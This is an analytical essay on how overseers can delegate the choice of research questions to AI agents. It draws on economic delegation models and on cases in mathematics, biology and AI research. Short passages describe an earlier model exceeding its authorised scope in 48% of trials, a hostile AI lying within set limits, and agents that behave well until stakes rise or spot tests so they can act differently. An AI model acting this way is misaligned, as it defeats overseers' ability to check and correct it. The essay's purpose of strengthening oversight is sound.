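Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that agents may soon be able to run most experiments, but that deciding what to measure belongs with conceptual research, which has no verifiable sign of progress. Automating the experiments first makes it more urgent to specify good measures. He adds that if developers are better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, optimising for the best available measure could leave them with a worse system than following their best guess. The same could happen in the flood laboratory if an agent spent a year optimising for a poor measure of forecast quality.

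### Results that change who decides

Overseers can usually tolerate some mistakes in review because others may catch them later. For example, if a director accepts a faulty study in March, a hydrologist may find the fault in June. This safeguard is weaker when the study leads the director to dismiss the hydrologists.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem. In the plan they criticise, one generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. The company then deploys the new agents, which help assess the generation after that. An error at any stage can mean that the next assessment relies on a system that shouldn't be trusted with it. In most fields, researchers learn from failures, but here the failure might be the release of a dangerous system, and there may be no safe chance to correct it.

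Even an accurate result can shift authority in a way that makes later errors harder to catch. Suppose an agent shows, correctly, that its questions about large rivers are better than the hydrologists'. If the director then lets it choose the questions about small rivers too, she has gone beyond the evidence and may have lost the hydrologists who could have told her so. An agent can also gain this kind of authority by designing the measure that later agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in the measure would spread to all the research that relied on it. An overseer can let an agent investigate such questions, but before the work starts, someone whose position doesn't depend on the answer should decide what evidence would be enough.

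### Harm before there is a result

Reviewing final results does not protect against harm that happens during the research. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

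That is a large improvement, but a perfect score can hide rare failures, just as the blind ranking test can. A run of 100 trials with no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Suppose one project in 200 causes damage of 1,000. In 100 projects, the expected damage is 500, more than the 320 that the agent's results are worth in the original example. Yet there is a 61% chance that the first 100 projects cause no damage, in which case a director who judged the agent by its record would probably see no reason to worry.

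Some experiments are irreversible. A false warning can lose a town's trust, and an organism that escapes from a field trial may be impossible to recover. A person therefore has to consider any irreversible action before the agent takes it. The director can require this without choosing the research question. For example, she could let the agent study how people respond to warnings but forbid it to send any.

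Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain, because the finding itself can be harmful. A study might identify the dams whose failure would put the most people at risk. The regional government could use it to decide which dams to strengthen, but a saboteur could use it to choose a target. The director can limit its spread by refusing to publish the study, but by then the finding is in the agent's files and perhaps its memory, and everyone who reviewed the study knows it. If she thinks such knowledge would do more harm than good, she has to stop the research before it produces an answer.

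Controlling which question an agent studies prevents only harm that someone can foresee. An agent might discover by accident which dam is most vulnerable while studying how rainfall fills reservoirs, a question that any sensible director would have approved. The director would then have to rely on the agent to recognise the danger, stop, and tell her before it wrote the finding into a report or passed it to other agents.

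## Setting limits on what an AI may investigate, and revising them

The director of the flood laboratory can forbid the studies whose dangers she foresees and still let her agent choose from thousands of others. Several arrangements let her keep part of the decision and leave the rest to the agent, and they differ in how much she has to know.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the overseer has to know |
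|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent recommends and she decides | How the agent's taste differs from hers, so that she can discount its advice |
| Veto | The agent proposes one study and she accepts or refuses it | Whether the study is better than what happens if she refuses |
| List | The agent submits several proposals and she picks one | What each proposal is worth, and whether the list leaves out anything good |
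| Permitted set | The agent picks any study within limits she has set | Whether a study falls within the limits, and which way the agent leans |
| Reserved share | The agent spends a fixed part of the budget as it likes | How much she can afford to lose |

She gives up the least with the reserved share. If the agent may use 10,000 of the 100,000 processor hours freely and α is 0.65, she loses about 3.5% of the year's value. She would lose 10% if every study it chose were worthless but harmless.

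A permitted set works only if she can tell whether a study is inside it. "Rivers with fewer than two gauges" is a usable limit because anyone can count gauges, but "important rivers" would leave the agent to decide which rivers are important.

Existing systems differ in how much say humans have over research topics. Maier reports that the people running the 936 agents chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In Research City, a system of some ten thousand AI researchers described in *A Society of Researchers* (2026), groups of agents filed about 150 proposals, and a panel of AI judges chose a few tens of them to fund. No human acted between the opening of a call for proposals and the first project reports. People can still influence such a system through the judges' instructions, but those instructions need checking too. The judges of method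 and value gave similar scores, while the judge of boldness scored the same proposals very differently. Either bold proposals were scarce or that judge was too harsh, and the paper suggests rescoring the proposals with altered instructions to find out.

### What advice, delegation and caps cost

We can compare several of these arrangements using a standard example from economics. Suppose research directions lie along a line, with the smallest rivers at 0 and the largest at 1. The director's best direction is equally likely to be anywhere between the two. The agent knows where it is but prefers a point d higher. The director's loss is the square of the distance between the direction the laboratory takes and her best one, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The agent's loss is the squared distance between the direction taken and its preferred point, which may lie a little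 beyond 1.

If she decides alone, she picks the middle, 0.5. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

She might ask the agent for advice and keep the decision. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much such advice can convey. If she believed precise reports, the agent would add d to every one of them, so she can't believe them. Vague reports can survive. At d = 0.1, the agent can truthfully report "low" when her best direction is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the best direction is exactly 0.3, the agent would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no reason to lie. A range of length L contributes L³/12 to her average loss, which comes to

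(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031

More detailed advice is impossible here because each range must be 4d, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. Two ranges fit only if 4d is less than 1, so advice conveys nothing once d reaches 0.25.

Under full delegation the agent always picks a point d too high, and the director loses d² every time.

She can also delegate with a cap, c, above which the agent may not go. When her best direction is below c − d, the agent picks its favourite and she loses d². When it is higher, the agent picks the cap. Her average loss is

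d²·(c − d) + [d³ + (1 − c)³]/3

Raising the cap slightly changes the loss by d² − (1 − c)² per unit, so the best cap is c = 1 − d, as long as d is no more than 0.5. The loss at that cap is d² − 4d³/3.

| Agent's bias d | Overseer decides alone | Most informative advice | Full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
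| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that an overseer should prefer delegation to advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. In the example, she loses d² by delegating and d² + 1/48 by relying on two-range advice. Delegation also beats deciding alone until d reaches about 0.29. Above that, a cap still lets her use some of what the agent knows.

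Holmström (1984) introduced the problem of choosing such a permitted set. As Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain, he found that an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the overseer's. Economists later named this result the ally principle. The table is consistent with it, since the cap falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the bias grows. At 0.5 the agent always picks the cap, so the director effectively decides alone.

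Dessein finds that an overseer who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose d is 0.1, so the agent prefers a direction 0.1 above the director's best, and a refusal means staying with last year's direction, 0.5. If her best direction is 0.55, the agent would like 0.65. But if he proposed 0.65 and she took it at face value, she would infer that her best direction is 0.55 and refuse, because 0.5 is closer. So the agent proposes 0.7, which suggests that her best direction is 0.6, as far from 0.5 as from 0.7. If she approves, she ends up 0.15 from her best direction, compared with 0.10 under full delegation. If she becomes suspicious, the agent has to exaggerate more. In one stable outcome, she refuses everything between 0.5 and 0.9, and her average loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full delegation. Other outcomes are possible,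 and some are better for her.

A veto and a cap can stop the same proposals, but the director sets the cap before the agent proposes anything, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. This argument applies to vetoes over matters of degree. It doesn't apply when the director refuses to let the agent send false flood warnings to a town, because the agent then has nothing to exaggerate.

### What a single line hides

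The director is unlikely to know d. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average d², which is 0.78. That is slightly tighter than the cap for a known bias of 0.2, because the larger bias does more damage.

If she also doesn't know the direction of the bias, she can add a floor at d. An agent biased upwards would never choose anything below d, so the floor has no effect in that case, and it protects her if the bias is downwards.

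Real research directions also differ in many ways at once. If she caps the size of the river, the agent can obey and still choose the small rivers with the best satellite pictures, or the questions that can be scored fastest. A limit on one feature may move the bias to another, so she should check what the agent chooses within the limits as well as whether it obeys them.

Even when the options lie along a line, the best set to permit is not always a single unbroken range. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which a single range is best, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the overseer's. If the agent is less aligned, forbidding some options in the middle can be better. An overseer may also forbid middle options to make an agent investigate properly, because an agent that can't fall back on a safe compromise has more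 to gain from finding out which extreme is right.

### When the overseer does not know the alternatives

Every direction on the line is always available, but in a laboratory, only the agent may know which studies are possible this month. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) examines this case. The overseer can verify the chosen project's characteristics but does not know which projects the agent passed over.

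Armstrong and Vickers prove that the director should forbid some studies that would do her some good. Suppose the agent can always run a study worth 20 to her, and sometimes also has one worth 80 to her that it likes less. If she permits both, the agent always picks the first and she gets 20. If she permits only studies worth at least 50, she gets 80 when the better study exists and nothing when it doesn't. The minimum gives her more on average whenever the chance of the better study is above one in four.

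The more studies the agent has to choose from, the stricter the director should be. We can calculate how much stricter using a simplified version of the model. In this version, each available study's value to the director is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100, and is unrelated to how much the agent likes the study. The number of available studies varies randomly around an average.

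| Average number of studies available | Best minimum value | Her average payoff if she permits anything useful | Her average payoff with the best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 32 | 33 |
| 10 | 56 | 50 | 69 |
| 50 | 85 | 50 | 90 |

The minimum hardly matters when the agent has two studies on average, but it nearly doubles her payoff when the agent has fifty, because she can demand an excellent study and still expect the agent to have one. A research agent that can think of fifty feasible studies in an afternoon should therefore face a higher minimum than a hydrologist who thinks of two a year, even if their preferences differ from hers by the same amount.

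The best rule in the full model also depends on how much the agent likes a study. With ten studies available, the director should accept any useful study that the agent barely likes, but require a value of at least 71 for the one it likes most. She can't observe how much an AI likes a study, so a single minimum value is more practical. That minimum would be too strict if the agent's taste and hers tended to agree, because the agent's favourites would then be likely to be good for her too. Armstrong and Vickers find that she should permit more in that case.

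Asking for a list does not always improve on this. Armstrong and Vickers show that a list has no advantage over a permitted set if she can verify only the study that goes ahead. If she can easily verify every proposal and knows that the agent has exactly two, she can demand both and choose the better one. But she rarely knows how many the agent has, and it can pad the list with inferior variations on its favourite. A language model can do this with almost no effort, so a rule such as "always submit five" may produce one serious proposal and four that are there only to fill the list.

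When the agent has to work to find projects, the overseer may instead have reason to permit some that are bad for her. In Armstrong and Vickers's model of search, the prospect of getting such projects makes the agent search harder. The overseer doesn't have this reason if the agent's effort doesn't depend on such rewards.

### When the agent may be hostile

So far the agent has had a known or guessable bias. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a decision-maker who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or hurt her. In their medical example, a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The payoff is 1 for each patient treated correctly and −1 for each treated wrongly. Without more information, the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of zero.

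The decision-maker now lets the AI use one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how that fact relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reveals this, and the average payoff is 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything she already knows. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6. Trusting the AI is worthwhile only if she thinks there is at least a 60% chance that it is on her side.

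She can limit how many patients a lie affects, even though she can't stop the AI from lying. Suppose the extra fact picks out slightly fewer than 20% of patients. The AI can no longer make the larger group look worth treating, because even if that group included every patient in need, they would make up less than half of it. The payoff now lies between about −0.2 and 0.2, and the AI needs to be only 50% likely to be friendly.

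Tightening the limit further, from 20% to 1%, reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the gamble any more favourable. A very tight limit therefore makes sense for an overseer who could not survive the worst case, or who expects to learn more about the AI before loosening the limit. If neither applies, she should either use the AI more widely or not use it.

The director could apply the same idea by limiting how much of next year's plan can depend on the agent's advice. But she would have less to check that advice against. Fudenberg and Liang's decision-maker has reliable data on how many patients need treatment, whereas few laboratories know what share of all possible studies is worth doing.

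*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how well aligned an agent must be before a rational person would delegate to it at all. Universal delegation, which means letting the agent make any decision, would require almost perfect alignment. Once the overseer knew what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of options, because if she disagreed about even one pair, someone could present the agent with that choice.

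Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who thinks rain is 50% likely and must accept or refuse a bet on it. Her agent always leans the right way but is underconfident, saying 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. She should still let the agent decide, whatever the price of the bet. If a ticket that pays a dollar for rain costs 90 cents, the agent will refuse it even when rain is certain, and she would have bought it on those days if she had known what the agent's forecast meant. But she would have refused it on her own too, so she loses nothing by delegating, and at some other prices she gains a lot.

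An agent may also have a longer reach, meaning it can do things the overseer can't. Suppose the director's own best study is worth 50, while the agent can combine thousands of satellite images to run one worth 100. If its choices among such studies give her 65% of what is possible, she gets 65 by delegating rather than 50. Greater reach can also make delegating the worse choice, because it brings worse options as well as better ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation techniques. A permitted set can include the satellite images and exclude the manipulation, which is a good reason to define it by what the agent may do as well as what it may study.

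### When many agents choose at once

An overseer with one agent worries that it will choose the wrong question. With a hundred agents, there is also a risk that they may all choose the same question, which is a problem even if the question is a good one. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 leading AI agents each picked their own project in AI safety. Their choices overlapped about as much as if they had been split evenly across some 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

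If 120 agents each chose one of 60 projects independently, with every project equally likely, they would cover about 52 different projects, and about 68 agents would be repeating another agent's work. With 890 projects to choose from, they would cover about 112.

The draw has four steps:

1. The agent divides the field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight according to how promising the examples are, ignoring how crowded the option seems.
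3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, because language models can't reliably pick at random in their heads.
4. It divides the chosen option in the same way and repeats the process until it reaches a single question it could test.

The agent still uses its own judgement to set the options and their weights. Agents that listed options and then took their favourite did not clearly spread out across projects, so the benefit came from the draw. Fantl could not measure how much is lost when the draw assigns an agent a project it thinks is less promising.

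An overseer who controls all the agents can do better by assigning directions. Suppose one project is worth 100, another is worth 80, and a second agent on the same project adds nothing. Two agents that both take the best project produce 100. If each picks a project at random with equal probability, they produce 135 on average, and if the overseer assigns them different projects, they produce 180. She needs to know enough to list the projects, but she does not have to rank them well. This may partly explain why loosely worded starting points helped one of the teams in the earlier experiments.

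Fantl can't assign directions to agents that work for other people, so she wrote a letter recommending the draw and put a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents, trying some 50 versions. A new title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Advice worked much better than orders, which made agents skip the letter. She also tells agents in the letter to ignore the draw if a person has already given them a direction.

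Letting the agents talk to one another is a more obvious remedy, and *Atria Dawn* (2026) recommends it after finding that agents propose similar research directions. It may not be enough. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while improving a piece of software. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and neither duplicate improved the score. For the second feature, one agent had posted a claim to the work, but the other had last checked the notes before the claim appeared. A shared list prevents this only if an agent has to reserve a project before starting it and the system refuses a second reservation.

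Some duplication is worthwhile. In Research City, several groups that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim and did not all reach the same answer, a disagreement that would have gone unnoticed with only one group. The overseer should choose which results to have repeated and keep the agents from communicating while they work on them.

Even well-organised agents hinder one another. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of a group of agents with one agent given more computing. Using ten times as many agents achieved only as much as giving one agent three to five times the computing. If the same rate continued, using a hundred times as many would be equivalent to 9 to 25 times the computing. An overseer with a fixed budget and no deadline may do better with fewer agents that each work for longer.

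### Authority on loan

By June, the director will want to change some of the limits she set in January. With human researchers, her freedom to change them is a weakness, because they may not believe she will keep her promises. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and that delegation inside an organisation is an informal arrangement that lasts only while the boss gains more from keeping her word than from breaking it.

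In the earlier worked example, the overseer can be strongly tempted to break her promise not to overrule the agent. At α = 0.8, delegation was worth about 0.046 more to her per project than control, because the agent worked harder. Suppose the agent picks a project that is worthless to her, and she knows of one worth 1. If she overrules the agent, she gains 1 today, but it never again believes that it has authority. She should keep her promise only if she expects at least 22 more projects.

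If an AI works equally hard with or without the promise, the promise has no benefit, and the overseer can withdraw authority whenever she likes. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study an intermediate case, in which a lasting overseer deals with a series of agents who each stay for one period, much as a laboratory outlasts the copies of a model that it runs. When the agents' bias is small, the best arrangement is still a cap.

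The director has another reason to keep her limits fixed for a while. Armstrong and Vickers point out that a minimum works only if the overseer sticks to it. When the agent reports that it has nothing good enough, she will be tempted to accept something worse, and if she gives in, the agent has no reason to offer its better study first. An AI might learn from its training, or from notes about earlier projects, that she gives in. She should therefore set dates in advance for revising the limits, and base any changes on evidence about past studies, not on the agent's claim that it has run out of permitted questions.

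### When to stop a line of work

A limit can also apply to how long an agent may pursue a direction. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Yingni Guo (2016) models an agent who values successes more than the overseer does and so wants to continue too long. The agent also knows more than the overseer about how promising the work was at the start. The overseer's best policy is to choose her own starting belief about the work's promise, update it as results arrive, and end the work when the belief falls to a set level. In effect, the agent has a deadline that each success postpones. Agents who privately think the work is unpromising stop before the deadline, so only optimistic ones reach it.

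Suppose the director thinks there is a 50% chance that satellite readings of soil moisture are a promising line of research. Each study has a 20% chance of success if the line is promising and a 5% chance if it isn't. A failure multiplies the odds that the line is promising by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and a success multiplies them by 4. If she stops the work when her estimate falls below 25%, seven failures in a row will end it, though one success along the way allows the agent eight more failures.

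The rule depends only on results and on the overseer's starting belief, so the agent can't extend its deadline by sounding confident. Guo shows that the overseer would not want to change the rule halfway through, which makes it easier to keep than most commitments.

Some agents have the opposite fault and give up too early. In Du and Chung's system, an AI supervisor keeps each agent on its approved direction for at least 60 time steps. The supervisor's instructions forbid it to choose, suggest or steer directions. The director could use both limits, requiring a minimum number of attempts before the agent may abandon a direction and making it stop once belief in that direction has fallen far enough.

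### A rule for extending trust

The director can decide how much to delegate by comparing the cost of checking the agent's choices with the cost of missing a bad one. Suppose she checks n of its choices and would have refused f of them. If she started with no idea how often it chooses badly, Bayes's rule puts the chance that its next choice is bad at

(f + 1)/(n + 2)

The person overseeing the AI can stop approving its choices one by one when the chance of a bad choice, multiplied by the harm it would do, is outweighed by the effort of checking a choice.

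If a bad choice wastes 50 times as much effort as a check takes, she can stop checking every choice once the estimated chance of a bad one falls below 2%, which takes 49 good choices in a row. She should still check a random few after that. If the next one she checks is bad, the estimate rises to 3.8%, and she goes back to approving each choice herself until she has seen 49 more good ones.

When a bad choice would lose 5,000, the same rule requires 4,999 good choices in a row. The agent is no less reliable than before, but fifty good choices can't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, which would be ruinous for studies with large potential losses, though tolerable for smaller ones. She can shorten the required run by limiting the loss from a bad choice, for example by capping the hours per study. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise calls for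 closer oversight of tasks that are irreversible or hard to verify than of tasks whose effects people can undo.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats an AI's authority as a weight from 0 to 1 on its recommendation. The organisation combines that recommendation with one from a process it has already validated, and changes the weight as evidence arrives. The evidence has to come from outside the AI, so the AI's own statements of confidence don't count. For the flood laboratory, the weight could be the agent's share of the processor hours, with the hydrologists' plan as the fallback. In Dixon's simulated tests, this adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good, but a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the validated process did better when the AI was consistently poor.

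A record also applies only to the model and instructions that produced it, since both seemed to affect the questions that Fujimura's agents proposed. When either changes, the director should go back to checking more choices until the new agent has its own record.

### Why good behaviour on small questions proves little about large ones

The rule assumes that an agent is as likely to choose badly on a large question as on a small one. This may be wrong even if the agent has no bad intent, because the two questions can require different kinds of judgment. Choosing which small river to study next requires knowledge of rivers and data, while choosing whether the region should rely on automatic warnings requires a view about public trust. An agent could make the first kind of choice well for years without showing whether it can make the second.

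A less innocent reason is that an agent with aims of its own might behave well until the stakes were high enough. Suppose the director thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent is like this. If such an agent always chose well on low-stakes questions, a thousand good choices would leave the chance at 10%, because an honest agent would have made the same choices. If it had a 1% chance of choosing badly on each one, a hundred good choices in a row would lower the chance to 3.9%, and three hundred would lower it to 0.5%. How much she learns depends on how often a bad agent chooses badly when little is at stake, and she has no record from which to estimate that.

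Tomašev and colleagues doubt that most current agents have hidden aims, but they add that models in controlled settings can already recognise when they are being tested and behave in ways that may not carry over to real use.

The director can make high-stakes evidence easier to collect. She might give the agent a realistic choice between expensive studies without telling it whether the laboratory will carry out its decision. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which an overseer similarly hides tests among real tasks. In that model, if there are enough tests, a misaligned AI that can't remember how many tasks it has done either reveals itself or behaves well because it might be in another test. The method fails if the agent can tell tests from real decisions, which is likely whenever a real decision leaves traces that a test lacks, such as messages from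 the regional government.

She can also raise the stakes gradually, from 2,000 hours per study to 4,000 and then 8,000, checking closely at every step, so that each increase requires only a modest extrapolation from the last. But some decisions can't be practised on a smaller scale. Studying which dams are most vulnerable is dangerous the first time, and she can't learn whether the agent would recognise that danger from its good choices about river gauges, however many it makes, so she should keep that decision herself.

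## Applying the steps to mathematics, biology and AI research

Some questions are dangerous to study, such as where a dam is weakest. Mathematics has few questions this dangerous, biology has more, and research on new AI systems may have the most. The fields also differ in how long it takes to check work compared with doing it, which largely determines how much an overseer loses by keeping control. The table lists the verdict for each field.

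| | Area | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | People decide | Agent decides, except for problems set aside for students | Agent decides |
| Biology | People decide | Agent proposes, people choose | Agent decides on analysis and routine tests, people on anything that could cause harm |
| AI research on successor systems | People decide | People decide, except for narrow tasks with a fixed score | Agent decides on narrow tasks, people on safety tests |

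### Mathematics: three hours per result

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, while The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* reports 722 research papers. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

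Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's math results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so a person or a program probably picked each problem before the agent started. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the problems were picked, although it has published statistics on how many the model attempted.

Choosing among known problems takes an overseer little effort, because mathematicians have been writing down their open problems for centuries. Making the agent wait for approval is a much bigger burden. If each approval takes two days, a three-hour job takes 51 hours, or 17 times as long. The overseer can avoid this delay by approving a list of problems in advance. Reviewing 1,000 problems at five minutes each would take her about 83 hours, and the agents could then work through them without stopping.

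Congruence is harder to assess, because it depends on whose aims count. A company that wants to test and advertise its model gains from solving almost any famous problem, so α between the company and its agent may be close to 1. But α measures only the overseer's payoff, so it leaves out the interests of a doctoral student who has spent two years on the same problem.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all of them replied before the October release. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so it may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI. Those who said they were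 less likely to stay had not necessarily decided to leave.

The written answers show how an AI's choice of problems can change what people choose to study. One respondent had avoided at least two projects for fear of spending two months on a known conjecture only for an AI to solve it. Another was unsure what to work on except problems that had never appeared in print, and a third thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. If mathematicians stop publishing their open problems, overseers will also lose the shared lists that make it so easy to choose a problem.

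The risk is greatest for long projects. Suppose an AI has a 3% chance each month of solving any given well-known problem. A student who needs two months to solve one has a 6% chance that the AI will solve it first, but a student who needs two years has a 52% chance. Students would have good reason to avoid long projects even if no AI ever worked on most of them.

Other respondents had benefited from AI. One had used it to settle several questions and was excited to understand the answers. Another cared only about knowing the answer, not how it was found. A third got stuck less often, but found it hard to look for a sixth idea after seeing five, and had missed some obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them.

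Output review works better in mathematics than almost anywhere else. OpenAI has published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much easier than checking a long proof. A failed attempt wastes a few hours of computing but doesn't hurt anyone.

A verified proof may still teach mathematicians very little. One respondent's project stalled for several weeks because of an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain clearly. OpenAI announced three further discoveries on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results meant.

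If an expert needs two weeks to understand a result and explain it to others, the 372 results would take one person about 14 years. The agents produced them in about 1,100 hours of computing. Many of the people who could do this work now think they are less likely to stay in academic mathematics. So computer-verified results can still fail the fourth condition for output review, because they may change who is left to choose the next problems.

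Outside mathematicians have some influence over these releases. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI describes an independent group that guides how the company reviews and communicates its results. Both steps happen after somebody has chosen the problem. The group could have more influence on direction if it also kept a list of problems that students were working on, and companies agreed to leave those problems alone for perhaps two years. The list would have to be confidential because others could use a public one to choose problems to solve.

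One respondent similarly suggests, on a smaller scale, that a supervisor should give a good small project to a doctoral student even if ChatGPT could do it. The respondent's first paper began with simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who then became a mentor. The project's value to the overseer depended partly on who did it, and no score for the finished proof would reflect that.

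Reserving a problem may leave it unsolved for two extra years and delay other work that depends on it. One company's restraint also achieves little if a rival, or an individual with an AI subscription, solves the problem anyway. In one respondent's laboratory, a visiting student heard about work in progress and then sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

For these reasons the reserved list should be short, and agents should be free to choose any other problem. People should still decide how much effort goes to each area, since this takes them little time. If students with reserved problems turn out to be just as likely to leave as the others, the list isn't helping and should end. If mathematicians, judging blind, come to value problems invented by agents as highly as their own, people would have less reason to keep even the choice of area. A growing backlog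 of proofs that nobody understands would be a reason to start fewer problems each month.

### Biology: when the test costs more than the review

Two AI systems for biology, both described in *Nature* in 2026, show how people and agents can share the choice of research direction. Google's co-scientist generates, compares and ranks hypotheses. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to decide what to try next.

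| Decision or task | Co-scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A scientist writes it | People name the disease |
| Hypotheses | The system proposes and ranks them | The system proposes and ranks them |
| Experiments | The system suggests them and scientists choose | The system proposes them |
| Laboratory work | People | People |
| Analysis of results | People | The system |

In Robin's best-known project, people asked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. After people tested some of them, Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and arrived at ripasudil, an existing glaucoma treatment. Robin had a great deal of authority over the questions and methods, but it did not choose the disease.

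R&D World says Google reports that its co-scientist system took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis matching a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The team had already chosen the question, so the result shows that the system can find a good answer, but not that it would have chosen the same question. The system also couldn't have replaced all of the team's years of work, because without their experiments nobody would have known that the hypothesis was right.

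Human control adds proportionally much less expense and delay in biology than in mathematics. Suppose a laboratory test takes six weeks and costs $30,000, and an expert's time costs $150 an hour. Spending an hour reviewing the proposal adds 0.5% to the cost. If a test is worth at least what it costs, the review pays for itself if it makes the chosen tests 0.5% more valuable. A two-day wait for approval adds about 5% to the six weeks, whereas the same wait made the mathematics job 17 times as long.

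The overseer still has to limit how much she reads. If the agent proposes 200 experiments and she can afford to run ten, spending an hour reading each proposal would cost $30,000, as much as one experiment. She could instead read the agent's top 30 and ten others drawn at random for $6,000. She could use the random ones to check whether the agent tends to rank the kind of study she wants too low.

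An agent that ranked diseases by its chance of success would tend to pass over rare ones, because they may have few published studies and no large collection of patient records. Patients, doctors and those who pay for the research should decide how to weigh a rare and severe disease against a common and mild one. They need to make this decision only occasionally, so keeping the choice of area with people takes very little effort.

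Judging individual proposals is harder. In the language-technology experiment by Si and colleagues, experts could barely predict which projects would succeed, and biologists may not do much better with an untested drug. A reviewer can more reliably notice that a proposal repeats earlier work, that a cheaper test would answer the same question, or that a positive result wouldn't help patients.

Reviewing only the finished results would be a poor substitute. A drug that works on cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient, and finding out can take years. The experiments can also cause harm if they involve patients, animals or dangerous microbes. Some findings are dangerous even when the experiments are safe. For example, a study of how bacteria resist antibiotics could help doctors but also show someone how to make an infection harder to treat.

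Slow review can seriously harm patients. If a project has a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that would help 100,000 people a year, a month's delay means that about 83 people miss out on help, on average. A two-day delay reduces that to between five and six. This is a strong argument for reviewing promising proposals quickly, but a much weaker one for skipping review, since a month spent testing the wrong drug delays the right one by just as long.

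If a test cost only $30, an hour of review would cost five times as much as the experiment, and approving each question would make little sense. Robot laboratories are making tests cheaper for some organisms, such as the baker's yeast that Chalmers's system studies. An overseer there could permit any experiment on a harmless strain within a fixed budget and review only other requests. She should also delegate more if an agent's choices repeatedly led to better results than experts' choices did with the same number of tests.

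### AI research that shapes the next AI

The strongest pressure to delegate comes from AI companies, whose agents already do much of the work. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes this as roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in the latest year.

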